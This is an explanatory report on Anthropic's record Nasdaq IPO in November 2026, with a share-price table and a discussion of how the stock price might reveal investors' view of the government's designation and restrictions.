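Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion. The sale overtook SpaceX's as the largest initial public offering ever, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). Demand was strong, and the company set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors.

Trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November. At the opening price of $111.50, the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). At the offer price, it would have been worth roughly $1.5 trillion. The price has since risen and fallen substantially.

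| Date (2026) | Share price | Compared with $83 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| Week of 23 November, low | $73.85 | −11% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| 3 December, high during the day | $123.18 | +48% |

Much of the early fall in Anthropic's share price seems to have had little to do with the company. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of the exchange's shares, fell 2.3% on the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) linked the later drop to a wider retreat in technology shares. It said the shares recovered amid debate about the company's growth and spending, and about proposals to slow some AI development.

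### What the share price can reveal

Anthropic had told investors that the government's actions might give them a negative view of the company. They had read about the February order, the surviving designation and the June restrictions, and they still bought more than $80 billion of shares. They may have demanded a discount for the government risk, but Anthropic was still able to raise money on a record scale.

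The size of that discount is much harder to find, because the price combines everything investors believe about the company. Suppose one investor thinks a share would be worth $120 if the government posed no danger, and sees a 10% chance that the government will halve its value. That investor should pay up to $114 (90% of $120 plus 10% of $60). A second investor who ignores the government but expects slightly lower sales might also pay $114, so the discount can't be worked out from the price alone.

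Beliefs about growth probably mattered much more than beliefs about the government. Before the sale, Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* put the likely valuation at about 31 times July's annualised revenue and more than ten times projected 2028 revenue. An analyst said that to justify this valuation, Anthropic would have to turn surging use into durable revenue, keep its customers and raise its profit margin from an estimated 44% to 70%. If government hostility permanently cost Anthropic 2% of its revenue and nothing else changed, a share worth $83 might lose about $1.66. By comparison, the price rose by nearly $15 on 30 November alone.

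A better method is to measure how the share price changes when the government does something unexpected, after allowing for changes in the rest of the market. So far this method has produced very little evidence, because the order, both designations, the June restrictions and the D.C. Circuit's ruling all came before Anthropic's shares began trading. Prediction markets were a rough substitute before then, and Mowshowitz read them as showing that Anthropic's value fell about 4% after the third-quarter revenue figure came out. A similar reading for 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation, would have been more useful.

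The full court's decision on whether to rehear the case may be the first good test of how much the designation worries investors. If the decision were a clear surprise and the shares barely moved, investors would seem to regard the designation as a minor problem. A large rise after a decision in Anthropic's favour would suggest that they had been valuing the company lower because of it. The share price reaction would mainly reflect their view of the designation, not of the separate risk that Commerce might restrict another model.

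Such a test can easily go wrong, as in early December, when the share price had more than one possible reason to rise. The shares reached their record on 3 December while investors were considering a government statement that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). Anthropic was also about to join the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies. The German report *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) said this could push the price up further. Funds that track the index have to buy the shares of every company in it, whatever the company's relations with the government.
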